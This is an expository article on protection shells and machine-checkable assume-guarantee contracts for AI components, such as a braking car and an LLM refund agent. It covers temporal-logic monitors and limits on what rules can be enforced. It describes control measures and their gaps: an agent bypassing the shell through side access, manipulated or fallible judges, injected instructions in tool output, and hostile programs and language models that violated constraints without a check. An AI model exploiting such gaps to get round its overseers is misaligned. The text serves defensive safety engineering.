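# Safety contracts between an AI component and its protection shell

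## The AI component, the protection shell and the contract between them

A protection shell is a trusted program that stands between an AI system and whatever the system can affect. It checks each output before it takes effect and can block or replace it. The AI component is the learned part inside the shell, such as a neural network that steers a car or a language model that makes payments through software tools. The shell treats all of the component's output as untrusted. The contract between them states, precisely enough for a machine to check, what the AI component must do and what its surroundings must supply before that obligation applies. The general idea is older than today's AI. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral dissertation, describes a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which paired a high-assurance controller with a high-performance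 one so that a system could have the safety of the simpler controller and the features of the more complex one.

In a simple example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle while a neural network chooses, several times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake. The shell uses only the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and its maximum braking, and the only action it can take itself is to brake fully. The difficulty is deciding how close the network may bring the car to the obstacle before the shell must take over.

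In a second example, which involves no physics, a language model answers a shop's customers and can use a tool to issue refunds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give such an agent a short policy that requires approval before any refund and limits each refund to 42 dollars. Checking a proposed refund takes one look at the record and one comparison of numbers, but the policy's omissions cause problems.

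### Why trust the shell and not the network

Ordinary safety engineering starts from a written specification of each component and checks the component against it. A learned component's only specification is its training data, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, and no data set covers every combination of inputs. Mathematical methods can certify that a network withstands some narrow kinds of disturbance, such as image changes below a fixed size, but they do not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing instead. Better theorem provers would help only partly, because someone has to write down a property before anyone can prove it, and it is unclear how to write "there is a car in this image" as a mathematical condition.

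Testing an AI component before release can miss dangerous flaws. One image classifier that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) cite an analysis of test drives in which the automated driving system disengaged. Faults accounted for 14% of the cases, and 69% came from what the industry calls functional insufficiencies, which are limits built into a function that become dangerous only in particular circumstances. Engineers look for these before release by repeatedly testing and redesigning the system. Hanselaar and colleagues doubt that this process is ever complete, and they point to a paper on improved pedestrian detection whose first figure contains a partly hidden pedestrian that the improved system missed. The problem is worse for systems that keep learning. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe in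 *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that nobody could verify the safety of such systems beforehand, even if they were safe, because their behaviour is unknown in advance and often random.

The shell has an easier job. To confirm that a list is in alphabetical order, a program only has to compare neighbouring entries, however complicated the sorting method was. Likewise, a shell can reject a 50-dollar refund without knowing why the language model proposed it. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare this with older fail-safes. A reactor's control rods drop by gravity when active control is lost, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what raised it. The software through which a language model acts is conventional code, and Moon and Varshney proved properties of one small example, PocketFlow, while allowing the model to output anything.

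How much easier the shell's job is depends on where it gets its facts. The refund amount is in the request, but the distance to an obstacle comes from sensors and perception software. Hanselaar and colleagues stress that a provably safe path is safe only with respect to the objects the car has detected. If the shell takes its list of objects from the same faulty perception as the network, it will approve the network's mistake. Some car designs therefore give the checker a separate, simpler picture of the road.

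The literature has no settled name for the shell. Könighofer and colleagues call it a "runtime enforcer" or a "shield", Moon and Varshney call it a "containment layer", and "monitor-actuator" and "doer-checker" are common terms in the car industry for the arrangement. Hanselaar and colleagues coined "Safety Shell" for a set of several driving systems that check one another. The designs also differ. Some shells only block the AI component's output, some correct it, and some switch to another controller.

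### Design by contract, and what changes when one party is an AI

The word "contract" comes from software engineering, specifically the method Meyer set out in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992). Meyer illustrates it with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver the package within four hours. One side's obligation is usually the other side's benefit, and the courier has no obligation to a client whose package weighs 6 kilograms.

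Software contracts have the same structure. A precondition must hold when one piece of a program calls another, and a postcondition must hold when the called piece finishes. Meyer illustrates this with a routine that adds a child to a node in a tree-shaped data structure. The precondition is that the child exists. The postcondition is that the node has one more child than before and that the child's record names the node as its parent. Contracts also include invariants, which every routine must preserve. In a binary tree, for example, each child's recorded parent must be the node it is attached to. An invariant may fail while a routine is running, provided it holds again at the end.

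For Meyer, a violation is always a bug that someone then finds and fixes. If a precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, and if a postcondition fails, it is in the routine. Run-time checks serve mainly for debugging, and programmers can switch them off. Meyer forbids a routine to test its own precondition a second time, because redundant checks add code that can itself fail.

This works badly when one of the parties is a neural network. Retraining may make an error rarer, but there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, and the National Academies expect that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. The check therefore has to stay on for as long as the system runs, and the shell needs a fallback for when the check fails, a simple, trusted behaviour that it uses in place of the AI's output. The fallback is full braking for the car, and for the refund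 agent it might be to refuse the payment and pass the case to a person. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, has a modest forerunner of the fallback in its "rescue clause", which after a failure only returns the data to a stable condition and does not try to finish the routine's work. Meyer's objection to extra checks still applies, however, and is a good reason to keep the shell small.

So a programmer in Meyer's scheme relies on the contract, while a shell enforces it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) draw the same distinction from commerce in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. People and companies honour agreements partly because a breach can cost them money. An AI agent is not generally a legal person, and even if it were, legal liability alone would give it no reason to care. Money also cannot make up for some harms. Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that agreements with agents need enforcement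 that prevents a breach, whatever the agent intends. Written instructions do not meet that standard, and neither does training, which makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

### The parts of a contract

Contracts for AI components consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "the refund is at most 42 dollars". The shell applies them to the trace, the recorded sequence of the AI's actions and their results. It needs the whole trace because many rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a rule may allow a 30-dollar refund only after an approval.

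The contract's assumption states what the surroundings must supply, and its guarantee states what the AI must do when the assumption holds. Engineers call the pair an assume-guarantee contract and write it in formal logic. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a policy service must provide valid authorisation data, and the agent must then keep its refunds within the authorised limit. A breach is an output, or a sequence of outputs, that violates the guarantee while the assumption holds. If the approval is already on record and the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund that exceeds the limit, the agent breaches the contract, and the shell can stop the refund before any money moves. If the policy service sends a wrong limit and the agent obeys it, the agent has not breached the contract, because the assumption did not hold.

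The distinction determines who must repair what, but it does not recover the shop's money. A shell that stopped intervening whenever an assumption failed would protect very little. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, therefore reports separately on the agent and its surroundings, but during operation it rejects events that permanently violate either half of the contract.

Many contract rules are safety properties in the technical sense, meaning that every violation shows at some finite point in the trace and nothing afterward can repair it. "No refund before approval" is a safety property because no later event can remove an early refund from the record. "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not one. While the session is open, the shell can never detect a violation of this rule, because the agent may still send the confirmation.

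### What the shell needs from the AI

A shell can keep a system safe by refusing every action, but then the system can't do its task. A car would stay parked, for example, and no customer would get a refund. For the shell and the AI to do the task safely together, the AI has to follow rules called cooperation requirements. There are at least three kinds.

The most demanding kind of requirement is to stay within the recoverable states, those from which the shell, acting alone, can still keep the system safe. A rule against hitting an obstacle is broken only at the moment of impact, when braking is useless. Könighofer and colleagues note that traditional enforcement methods generally intervene when the system is about to violate a rule, which may be too late for a learned system in a physical environment. The contract therefore has to forbid any combination of speed and distance from which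 full braking can no longer stop the car in time. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a crash is easy to identify as an unsafe state, but it is much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one. Which states are recoverable also depends on the shell's fallback. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state. A shell that can only brake therefore has fewer recoverable states there than the braking distance suggests.

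The AI must also deliver its outputs in a fixed form and on time. A shell cannot check an output such as "give the customer something back" against a limit of 42 dollars. In Moon and Varshney's design, the model has to choose from a typed list of actions, which sets out in advance every kind of effect the software permits. The contract also needs a deadline, because a car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second whether or not the network has produced its next command. The shell has to treat a missed deadline as a breach and use the fallback, and its own check must fit into the same interval. Deadlines can be much longer in commerce. In a contract described by Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip. If the work is still incomplete 30 days after signing, their shell, the Airlock, ends the contract and refunds the 300 euros it has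 been holding.

Finally, every effect the AI can have on the world must pass through the shell. If the refund agent also had the password to the shop's bank account, it could bypass the 42-dollar limit. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, and Moon and Varshney call it "effect exclusivity". Whoever builds the system must prevent breaches, because inspecting outputs doesn't reveal actions that never reach the shell. In the travel contract, the Airlock keeps the client's passport. The agent can ask the Airlock to send it to the approved consulate, but never receives the contents and so can't leak them by another route. Flaws in the operating system or hardware could still open a way around the shell, and Moon and Varshney leave those to separate isolation measures underneath it.

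### Who answers for safety

Designers ask the AI component to keep the contract, but the system's safety must not depend on its doing so. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) reports a direct test of this principle, in which a control system received proposals from deliberately hostile programs and from language models. Without a check on the proposals, the hostile programs and the two larger language models violated the system's constraints in 98 to 100% of episodes. When the check was added, no forbidden action took effect. Another attacker, trained to find the most costly permitted actions, raised the system's costs but caused no violations.

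How well the AI keeps the contract still matters a great deal, because the shell's interventions have serious drawbacks. If the shell's sensors report an object that is not there, the shell may brake hard on an empty road. This is a false block, an intervention against an output that kept the contract. It interrupts the journey, and Hanselaar and colleagues add that the harshness of the manoeuvre also makes the car less safe. Even when an intervention is justified, the fallback seldom completes the task. The better the AI keeps the contract, the less often passengers and customers have to put up with the fallback.

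This arrangement shifts trust to the shell and to the people who write the contract. Moon and Varshney list what their proof takes for granted, including the safety policy, the match between modelled and real effects, and the proof-checking software. Of these, the policy is the most open to ordinary human error, and Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that has the wrong content. The refund policy shows how easily this happens. Xiao and colleagues have a predicate that tests whether an account matches the customer's, but their example guarantee does not use it, so a 40-dollar refund to a stranger's account satisfies the contract once an approval is on record.

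## How a contract is written so that a machine can check it

A program can check a refund policy only if the policy leaves nothing to interpretation. Engineers write an assume-guarantee contract as a triple, C = (V, A, G), in which V lists the variables the contract may mention, A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory at book length, and Xiao and colleagues build on it for language-model agents. A and G are sets of behaviours. For the refund agent, a behaviour is the trace of one session, so A contains every possible session in which the agent's surroundings behaved as assumed, and G contains every possible session in which the agent met its guarantee.

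### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A component satisfies the contract when every behaviour it can produce lies in G or outside A. If M is the set of the component's behaviours and Aᶜ is everything outside A, the condition is M ⊆ G ∪ Aᶜ. A session in which the policy service sent a wrong refund limit lies outside A, so nothing the agent does in that session violates the contract.

In *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services*, Zech and David (2026) describe a contract for a service that predicts a building's energy use from occupancy and weather data. The contract assumes that occupancy readings are at most 5 minutes old and at least 90% complete over a 15-minute window, and that weather data are at most 15 minutes old. Under these assumptions, it guarantees a forecast accuracy of at least 0.95. If the weather feed stalls for an hour and the forecast is poor, the service has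 not violated the contract, because the weather data were too old. Engineers can also check, before connecting the parts, that what the data suppliers promise meets the assumptions. For example, suppliers who promise occupancy data within 3 minutes and 95% complete, and weather data within 10 minutes, meet them. Zech and David have not yet built the prototype that would generate the run-time checks.

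The condition M ⊆ G ∪ Aᶜ covers every behavior a component could produce, and nobody can list all of those for a neural network. A shell therefore cannot establish that the AI component satisfies the contract. Instead, it checks one trace at a time.

Two simple tests catch some badly written contracts. A contract is compatible if A is not empty, which means that some surroundings could meet the assumption. It is consistent if G ∪ Aᶜ is not empty, which means that some component could satisfy the contract. Consistency is a weak test because every session outside A counts as satisfying the contract. If a guarantee requires a refund that is both above 50 dollars and below 42, no agent can deliver it, but the contract is still consistent as long as the assumption can fail. A more useful test is whether A and G can hold in the same session.

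One contract can also replace another by refining it, which *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (2022) describes as relaxing the assumptions and strengthening the guarantees. A contract with a 30-dollar limit refines one with a 42-dollar limit if it assumes no more about the surroundings, so a shop can adopt it without disrupting anything that relied on the old limit. Theorists define refinement for contracts in "saturated" form, in which G includes everything outside A. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) explains that saturating a contract does not change which components satisfy it or which surroundings suit it. Other rules combine the contracts of several components into one for the whole system, but Xiao and colleagues leave refinement and combination for agents to future work.

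### Why the assumption and the guarantee stay apart

If a programmer merged the two halves into a single rule, "if A, then G", it would permit exactly the same sessions, but the shop could no longer tell whether a session satisfied the rule because the agent behaved well or because the policy service failed. *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems* (Westman and Nyberg, 2017) uses contracts to divide responsibility in systems that mix software with electrical and mechanical parts.

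Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent sorts the predicates in V by who decides them. The agent decides which tool it calls and with what arguments, while its surroundings decide what the tool returns, what the user types, which permissions the agent holds and what other agents do. This division follows older work on embedded systems, including *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007), which was meant for projects split among distributed designers. An assumption may use only predicates that the surroundings decide, so the agent cannot directly make an assumption false and void its own contract. It might still do so indirectly, since what it sends to a tool affects what the tool returns.

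During a session, each contract has one of three values:

- IDLE means that the assumption has failed for good and the contract no longer binds the agent.
- FAIL means that the guarantee has failed for good while the assumption has not.
- ACTIVE covers everything else, including sessions in which the agent still has something left to do.

A FAIL can be provisional, because blame that depends on later events is settled only when the trace is complete. Suppose the assumption is that the policy service will confirm its data by the end of the session. If the agent exceeds the limit and the confirmation never arrives, the final evaluation changes the value from FAIL to IDLE.

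### Temporal logic for sessions that end

Sets of behaviours are convenient for proofs, but a program cannot store an infinite set of sessions. *Pacti* (2023) makes this point about the standard definitions and replaces the sets with written constraints. ContrAgent uses formulas of linear temporal logic over finite traces. The logic adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | When it holds at a given action |
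|---|---|
| next p | There is a next action, and p holds there |
| eventually p | p holds at this action or a later one |
| always p | p holds at this action and every later one |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every action before that |

The original version of the logic describes traces that go on forever. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use the finite version because a business process, such as handling an order, is expected to end. A customer-service session is also expected to end, so "eventually a confirmation" is definitely false if the session closes without one.

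The end of a session also complicates the "next" operator, because the last action has no successor. At that point the ordinary operator is false, while a variant called "weak next" is true. Suppose a rule requires the next action after any refund to be a confirmation. An agent that issues a refund and then ends the session satisfies this rule under weak next but breaks it under the ordinary operator, which ContrAgent uses.

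"Until" is stricter here than in everyday use, because "no refund until approval" also requires the approval to happen. A conversation in which a customer only asks about opening hours would therefore not satisfy the rule. To constrain only the order, Xiao and colleagues require either no refund until a policy check or no refund at all. They write other rules in the same way, including one that forbids anyone to change the file after a money-laundering check and one that allows at most two transfers.

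A formula can differ from its English description. In one example, the description requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a new confirmation before it sends anything. The formula requires only that a confirmation come before anything is sent. It doesn't refer to the reading, so a confirmation obtained before the reading would satisfy it.

### From a formula to an automaton

Standard methods translate any such formula into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a table with a fixed number of states that gives exactly one next state for each current state and each combination of true and false predicates. The automaton reads one action at a time and stores only its current state. Some states are marked as accepting, and a finished trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in one of them.

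A shell needs a verdict before the session is finished. De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish four, and Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, describe how to read them off the automaton:

- Permanently true: the current state is accepting, and so is every state reachable from it.
- Temporarily true: the current state is accepting, but a non-accepting state is reachable.
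- Temporarily false: the current state is not accepting, but an accepting state is reachable.
- Permanently false: neither the current state nor any reachable state is accepting.

The verdict "temporarily false" means that an obligation is still pending, and only "permanently false" justifies blocking an action. A safety property is never "temporarily false", because every violation of it is final.

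Automata can be very large, and in the worst case the computation needed to build one is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Winkler and colleagues compared automata with progression, a method that rewrites the formula after each action so that it contains only what remains to be checked. They combined rules mined from real business logs into long formulas and tested 3,637 pairs of a formula and a trace, with a three-minute limit for each pair. Automata finished 2,621 pairs and progression finished 3,535. When both methods finished, automata were typically faster, so a shop that checks thousands of sessions against one short policy may still prefer them.

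ContrAgent uses a simpler form of progression and checks each contract separately, which keeps the formulas short. It reports a permanent violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false". That report is always correct but can come late. For example, no future session can satisfy "the file never changes again, and the file eventually changes", but simplification alone may not reduce this formula to "false". The shell would then let through the action that made the contract impossible to satisfy. Winkler and colleagues avoid this by testing after every action whether the remaining formula can still be satisfied. In their experiments without arithmetic, these tests took 62% of the running time on average.

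### How an action becomes true or false

Before the automaton or the rewritten formula can advance, ContrAgent evaluates every predicate on the proposed action. For a first refund proposal of 50 dollars by an agent with permission to issue refunds, some of the results would be:

| What the predicate reads | Predicate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tool called | The tool is "refund" | True |
| Argument | The amount is at most 42 dollars | False |
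| Counter | The session has had at most one refund, counting this one | True |
| Permission | The caller may issue refunds | True |

Other predicates search text for a pattern, compare a field with a stored value such as the customer's identity, or track how much text the model has processed. All of them are fixed calculations that use no language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. They are only as reliable as the software that reports the events, and Xiao and colleagues do not defend this reporting channel against tampering.

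The automaton receives only "false" for the test against 42, not the number 50, and the counters stay outside it. This keeps the number of states finite but restricts what a contract can express. A rule that compares values from different moments, such as "each reading is higher than the last", needs a richer logic in which no method can always determine the verdict. Progression often works even there. On 36 examples with arithmetic, Winkler and colleagues got results for 32 with progression and 19 with automata.

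The predicate for "approval" also has to test the approval tool's answer. If it tested only whether the agent called the tool, the contract would allow a refund even when the manager had refused the request. A predicate about a tool's result cannot stop the call that produced it, because the result does not exist until the tool has run.

### The refund contract, step by step

The guarantee in Xiao and colleagues' example uses "and" to join the policy's two rules, "no refund until approval" and the 42-dollar limit. The assumption is "true", so it cannot fail and the contract never becomes IDLE.

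An automaton for this guarantee needs three states. It starts in "waiting", which is not accepting because the approval is still missing. An approval moves it to "approved", which is accepting. A refund while it is waiting, or a refund above 42 dollars at any time, moves it to "broken", and no action leads out of that state. No state is permanently true, since a refund above 42 dollars remains possible until the session ends.

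The session below includes a second contract to show a pending obligation after a refund. This contract requires every refund to be followed eventually by a confirmation. Xiao and colleagues give only the 50-dollar proposal after an approval as an example, and the other steps follow from their definitions.

| Event | Refund contract | Confirmation contract | Shell's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | ACTIVE, approval pending | ACTIVE, nothing pending | Allows it |
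| An approval goes on record | ACTIVE, nothing pending | ACTIVE, nothing pending | Allows it |
| The agent proposes a 50-dollar refund | FAIL | Not affected, because the call is rejected | Blocks it and removes it from the trace |
| The agent proposes a 42-dollar refund | ACTIVE, nothing pending | ACTIVE, confirmation pending | Allows it |
| The agent sends the confirmation | ACTIVE, nothing pending | ACTIVE, nothing pending | Allows it |

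Removing the rejected proposal from the trace matters because a contract that becomes "broken" stays broken. If the 50-dollar call stayed in the trace, the contract would remain at FAIL and the agent could never make a permitted refund. If the session ended after the 42-dollar refund but before the confirmation, the confirmation contract would change from ACTIVE to FAIL, even though the shell never had a reason to block anything.

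The walk-through also exposes a gap in the policy. "Until" controls only what happens before the first approval. After that, the agent could issue ten refunds of 42 dollars each without violating the contract. Adding the predicate that allows at most one refund per session would close the gap, but a shop that handles several orders in one session would need a finer limit, such as a separate count for each order.

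### Testing a library of contracts for conflicts

A shop will have many contracts, and two that are each sensible may be impossible to satisfy together. ContrAgent tests a library of contracts by joining every assumption and every guarantee with "and" and checking whether any trace could satisfy the result. The solver treats each numerical comparison as a plain true-or-false statement, so ContrAgent must also supply the relevant arithmetic, such as the fact that a count of at most 5 cannot exceed 7.

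If no trace exists, the software looks for minimal sets of contradictory clauses, meaning sets that would become satisfiable if any one clause were removed. It then checks whether the assumptions in each set can all hold at once. If they can, the guarantees conflict and someone has to change a contract. If they can't, as with one contract for weekdays and another for weekends, the contracts never apply at the same time and there is no conflict to report.

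This test can miss conflicts that arise only in particular circumstances. Suppose a new contract says that whenever a customer reports a damaged item, the agent must eventually refund at least 50 dollars. This conflicts with the 42-dollar limit, but a session with no damage report satisfies both contracts, so the library passes. Once a customer reports damage, the agent cannot comply with both. If the damage report were in the assumption instead, the test would have to check sessions that contain one and would find the conflict.

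De Giacomo and colleagues handle circumstantial conflicts during operation. Their method lets an author write rules about the status of other rules, including which of two takes priority when they conflict. The shop could give the 42-dollar limit priority, for example. A rule can also impose a compensating duty once another rule has been permanently violated. The researchers implemented the method as a plug-in for ProM, a program for analysing business processes.

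### Two other contract formats from 2026

ContrAgent is a working program that Xiao and colleagues tested on four benchmarks. Two other formats from the same year cover matters that its contracts leave out, but they have been tested much less.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a behaviour contract with five parts: the context and required evidence, the kind of request, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and limits on time, cost and tool use. Its most useful addition is a record of whether each piece of evidence was found, was absent after a successful search, could not be retrieved or was out of date. A ContrAgent predicate is either true or false, so its author has to decide which of the two a failed database lookup counts as. Under Song's contract, an agent that lacks required evidence must decline to answer or pass the case to a person. The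 verdict can be "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate", and for safety rules an indeterminate verdict counts as a failure.

Song demonstrates the difference with a small program that allocates electrical power. The demand is 600 kilowatts, one site can supply 400, and the record for the other site is missing. An ordinary version treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the site with the missing record. Song ran this program and its tests, but it contains no language model. The figures in a second case study, about approving product reviews, are invented for illustration. A language model acting as a grader may also supply parts of the verdict, although Song uses fixed tests for the safety rules.

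*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a runtime assurance contract that governs how much authority an agent has at each moment. Its six parts are the limits on independent action, the conditions under which a component may do a task, a policy for retrying, escalating or stopping, the human reviewers and their capacity, the record of evidence, and a set of mandatory gates. Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown, and only a pass lets the action proceed. An approval applies to one exact version of the proposed action and its context. If a manager approves a $30 refund and the agent changes it to $40, the approval lapses. If no qualified reviewer can respond by the deadline, the action waits or stops.

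Zabolotnii compares the gates with a common alternative that adds up weighted risk signals and refuses an action when the total reaches a threshold. One vendor's published example uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, so no single alarm can stop an action. For yes-or-no alarms that can each occur alone, Zabolotnii proves that the sum matches the gates in every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25, so that any one alarm is enough to stop the action.

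Zabolotnii presents this contract as a schema for policies and has tested it only on artificial cases. On 18 short hand-written traces, a program implementing the full contract made the expected decision every time, while a version that checked only the current state of the gates got 12 right. In another test, a separately written program that kept the same record of versions and approvals matched the contract on all 72 attempted actions in a simulated software project. The benefit seems to come from this record, so any format that stores the same facts could provide it.

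## Which rules a shell can enforce exactly, and which only with errors

As the confirmation contract showed, a shell cannot enforce every rule that an engineer can write as a formula. Security researchers studied such limits long before language-model agents existed, because firewalls and operating systems also check the actions of running programs.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about future steps. If the next step would break the rule but a later one could repair the violation, the monitor must still halt the program, because the program might end before the repair. It therefore also stops runs that would have ended up satisfying the rule. Schneider concluded that these monitors can enforce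 only safety properties, which are rules whose violations no later step can repair.

In one of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller's program may do nothing except serve that customer, but it cannot enforce the rule that every paying customer gets served, because the program could stop.

A shell cannot enforce some rules exactly, because checking them requires comparing several traces. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the example of a published report that must read the same whichever of two secret memos its author has seen. Any one trace contains only one of the memos, so a monitor has no second trace to compare it with. Designers can substitute a stricter safety property, such as "send no messages after reading a secret file", but this also blocks harmless messages.

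A monitor can't enforce every safety property. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property because an eleven-second wait can't be undone, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the limit were ten program steps, halting the program would prevent the violation. A car presents the same problem as the time limit because it keeps moving when the shell refuses a command.

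### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), modelled such monitors as "edit automata", which can suppress an action and insert it again later. They required the monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a sequence of actions unchanged if the sequence already obeys the rule.

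An edit automaton can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It holds each payment in a buffer while the program continues as if the payment had gone through. When the program sends the confirmation, the automaton releases both. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never happens, and the rule still holds. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule, because the rule isn't a safety property.

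The method works for rules under which an endless trace is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a point where the trace so far is valid. Database transactions have this structure. The method can fail when obligations overlap. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the program always starts a new payment before confirming the last one. Every payment eventually gets its confirmation, but at least one is always outstanding, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can safely release the buffer. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument about resources that a program must close after opening.

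Buffering also requires that nothing outside the monitor depends on the delayed action. A monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. If it holds back a payment until the agent writes a confirmation, and the agent needs the bank's receipt number to write one, neither will happen. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) extends the theory to monitors that cannot suppress every action.

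In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) examines the case that matters most for agents with tools, in which the shell must decide on each action before it takes effect and cannot reverse it afterward. Suppose a rule permits a payment only if the agent then sends a confirmation. When the agent proposes the payment, a transparent shell must allow it, because the agent may still send the confirmation and comply with the rule. But if the agent never sends it, the money has already gone and the shell has failed to be sound. No such shell can therefore enforce this rule both soundly and transparently.

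The designer can instead change the rule to "No second payment until the first has a confirmation", a safety property that limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. Alternatively, the shell can send the missing confirmation itself when the session closes. Ray's proof does not cover that design, because the shell in the proof acts only in response to the agent's proposals.

### What an exact shell has to remember

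Ray's main theorem covers shells that can allow an action, block it or substitute another. It assumes that every predicate the shell consults is always correct, and that blocking an action has no effect on the outside world. It applies to any rule that at least one trace satisfies. A shell can then enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
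- The shell's memory is sufficient to recognise every history that the rule still permits.

The memory in the theorem consists of a fixed set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, including separate ones for each recipient or account. The "if" direction is straightforward. The shell tracks the history and refuses exactly those actions that would take it outside the permitted histories. Only such an action can violate a safety property, so the shell prevents every violation, and it never refuses a compliant agent.

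For the other direction, if a rule is not a safety property, there is a forbidden endless trace whose every finite beginning could still continue into a permitted trace. Transparency requires the shell to allow the next action at each step, so it allows the whole forbidden trace. The argument still holds if the shell can substitute actions or make random choices.

Ray applies the theory to an assistant that can send emails and transfer money, under three rules:

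| Rule | What the shell must remember | Can it enforce the rule exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to one recipient must not exceed a daily cap | A running total for each recipient and day | Yes, given a trusted clock |
| The assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | Yes |
| No email may carry personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list | The approved list | Only if something can recognise personal data without error |

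If the cap is 100 dollars per recipient per day, the assistant might transfer 60 dollars to Ann and then propose another 50. The shell adds 50 to Ann's total, gets 110 and blocks the transfer. A 50-dollar transfer to Ben passes, because Ben has a separate total. The shell uses new counters each day, so it never has to reset the old ones.

The personal-data rule is also a safety property, since nobody can recall a sent email, but the shell has no reliable test for violations. A fixed program can check whether an address is on the approved list. Deciding whether a paragraph reveals someone's medical history takes judgement, and the judge, usually another language model, makes mistakes.

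### Whether a rule set can ever block anything

A rule that can never block anything probably contains an error, which its writer would want to find before using the rule. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such "vacuous" checks in the loops that run AI agents. The tool found 47 vacuous checks in 57 loops from the developers' own catalogue, all in code that had already passed review.

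Ray proves that if the rule language is too rich, no tool can find every rule set that never fires. Two counters are enough, provided each can go up and down and the rules can test whether it is zero. A shop might use one for its stock of a product and one for a customer's store credit. With these counters, a rule set can imitate any computer program, and an engineer can make it block an action exactly when the imitated program finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a rule set ever blocks anything could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

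The shell can still run such a rule set by updating the counters at each action and looking up whether to block. Only the check in advance is impossible in general.

Ray also describes a restricted class of rules for which the check always gives an answer. In these rules, counters can only go up, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. A test for one recipient cannot refer to another recipient's counter. Two simplifications make the analysis finite. First, once a counter has passed the highest number used in any test, its exact value no longer matters, so a cap of 100 dollars needs only the whole-dollar totals from 0 to 100 and a single category for everything higher. Second, every recipient has the same rule, so the tool needs to examine only one recipient. The memory needed grows moderately with the size of the rule set, but the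 search can still be slow.

The class includes many everyday controls, such as spending caps, rate limits, login before access, and no sending after revocation. It excludes rules that compare two running totals, such as "refunds must never exceed sales".

Approving a whole program, such as a script that an agent has written, is harder than approving one action at a time. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves that no finite set of rules can confirm every program that never opens a given safe, although running a program that does open it will eventually reveal this. If the requirement covers only the program's first million steps, a checker can settle every case, but doing so takes about a million steps. A shell that intercepts the script's actions while the script runs doesn't need to predict them.

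### Rules that need a fallible judge

For a rule like the one on personal data, the judge scores each proposal, and the shell blocks the proposal if its score reaches a threshold. The shell can therefore let a violation through (a miss) or block a proposal that follows the rule (a false block). A lower threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the best possible trade-off between blocking compliant proposals and allowing violations. For each proposal, the ideal judge calculates how much more likely the available evidence would be if the proposal were a violation than if it were compliant, and the shell blocks the proposal when this ratio is high enough. If a judge already makes the best use of its information, adding more judges with the same information cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. New information,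 such as the messages that led up to the proposal, can help.

Ray tested whether judges use the origin of a request. Each of 123 pairs contained the same tool call twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that ignored the origin would score 0.5. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, one with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with half a billion scored exactly 0.5.

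Designers can add a judge to exact rules without weakening them by requiring both to approve each action. Anything the exact rules would block then stays blocked, however bad the judge is. *Bounded Loops* proves this and points out that an attacker who manipulates the judge into approving an action gains nothing against the exact rules. The judge can still wrongly block actions that the exact rules would allow.

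### Calibration, and why it can end in blocking everything

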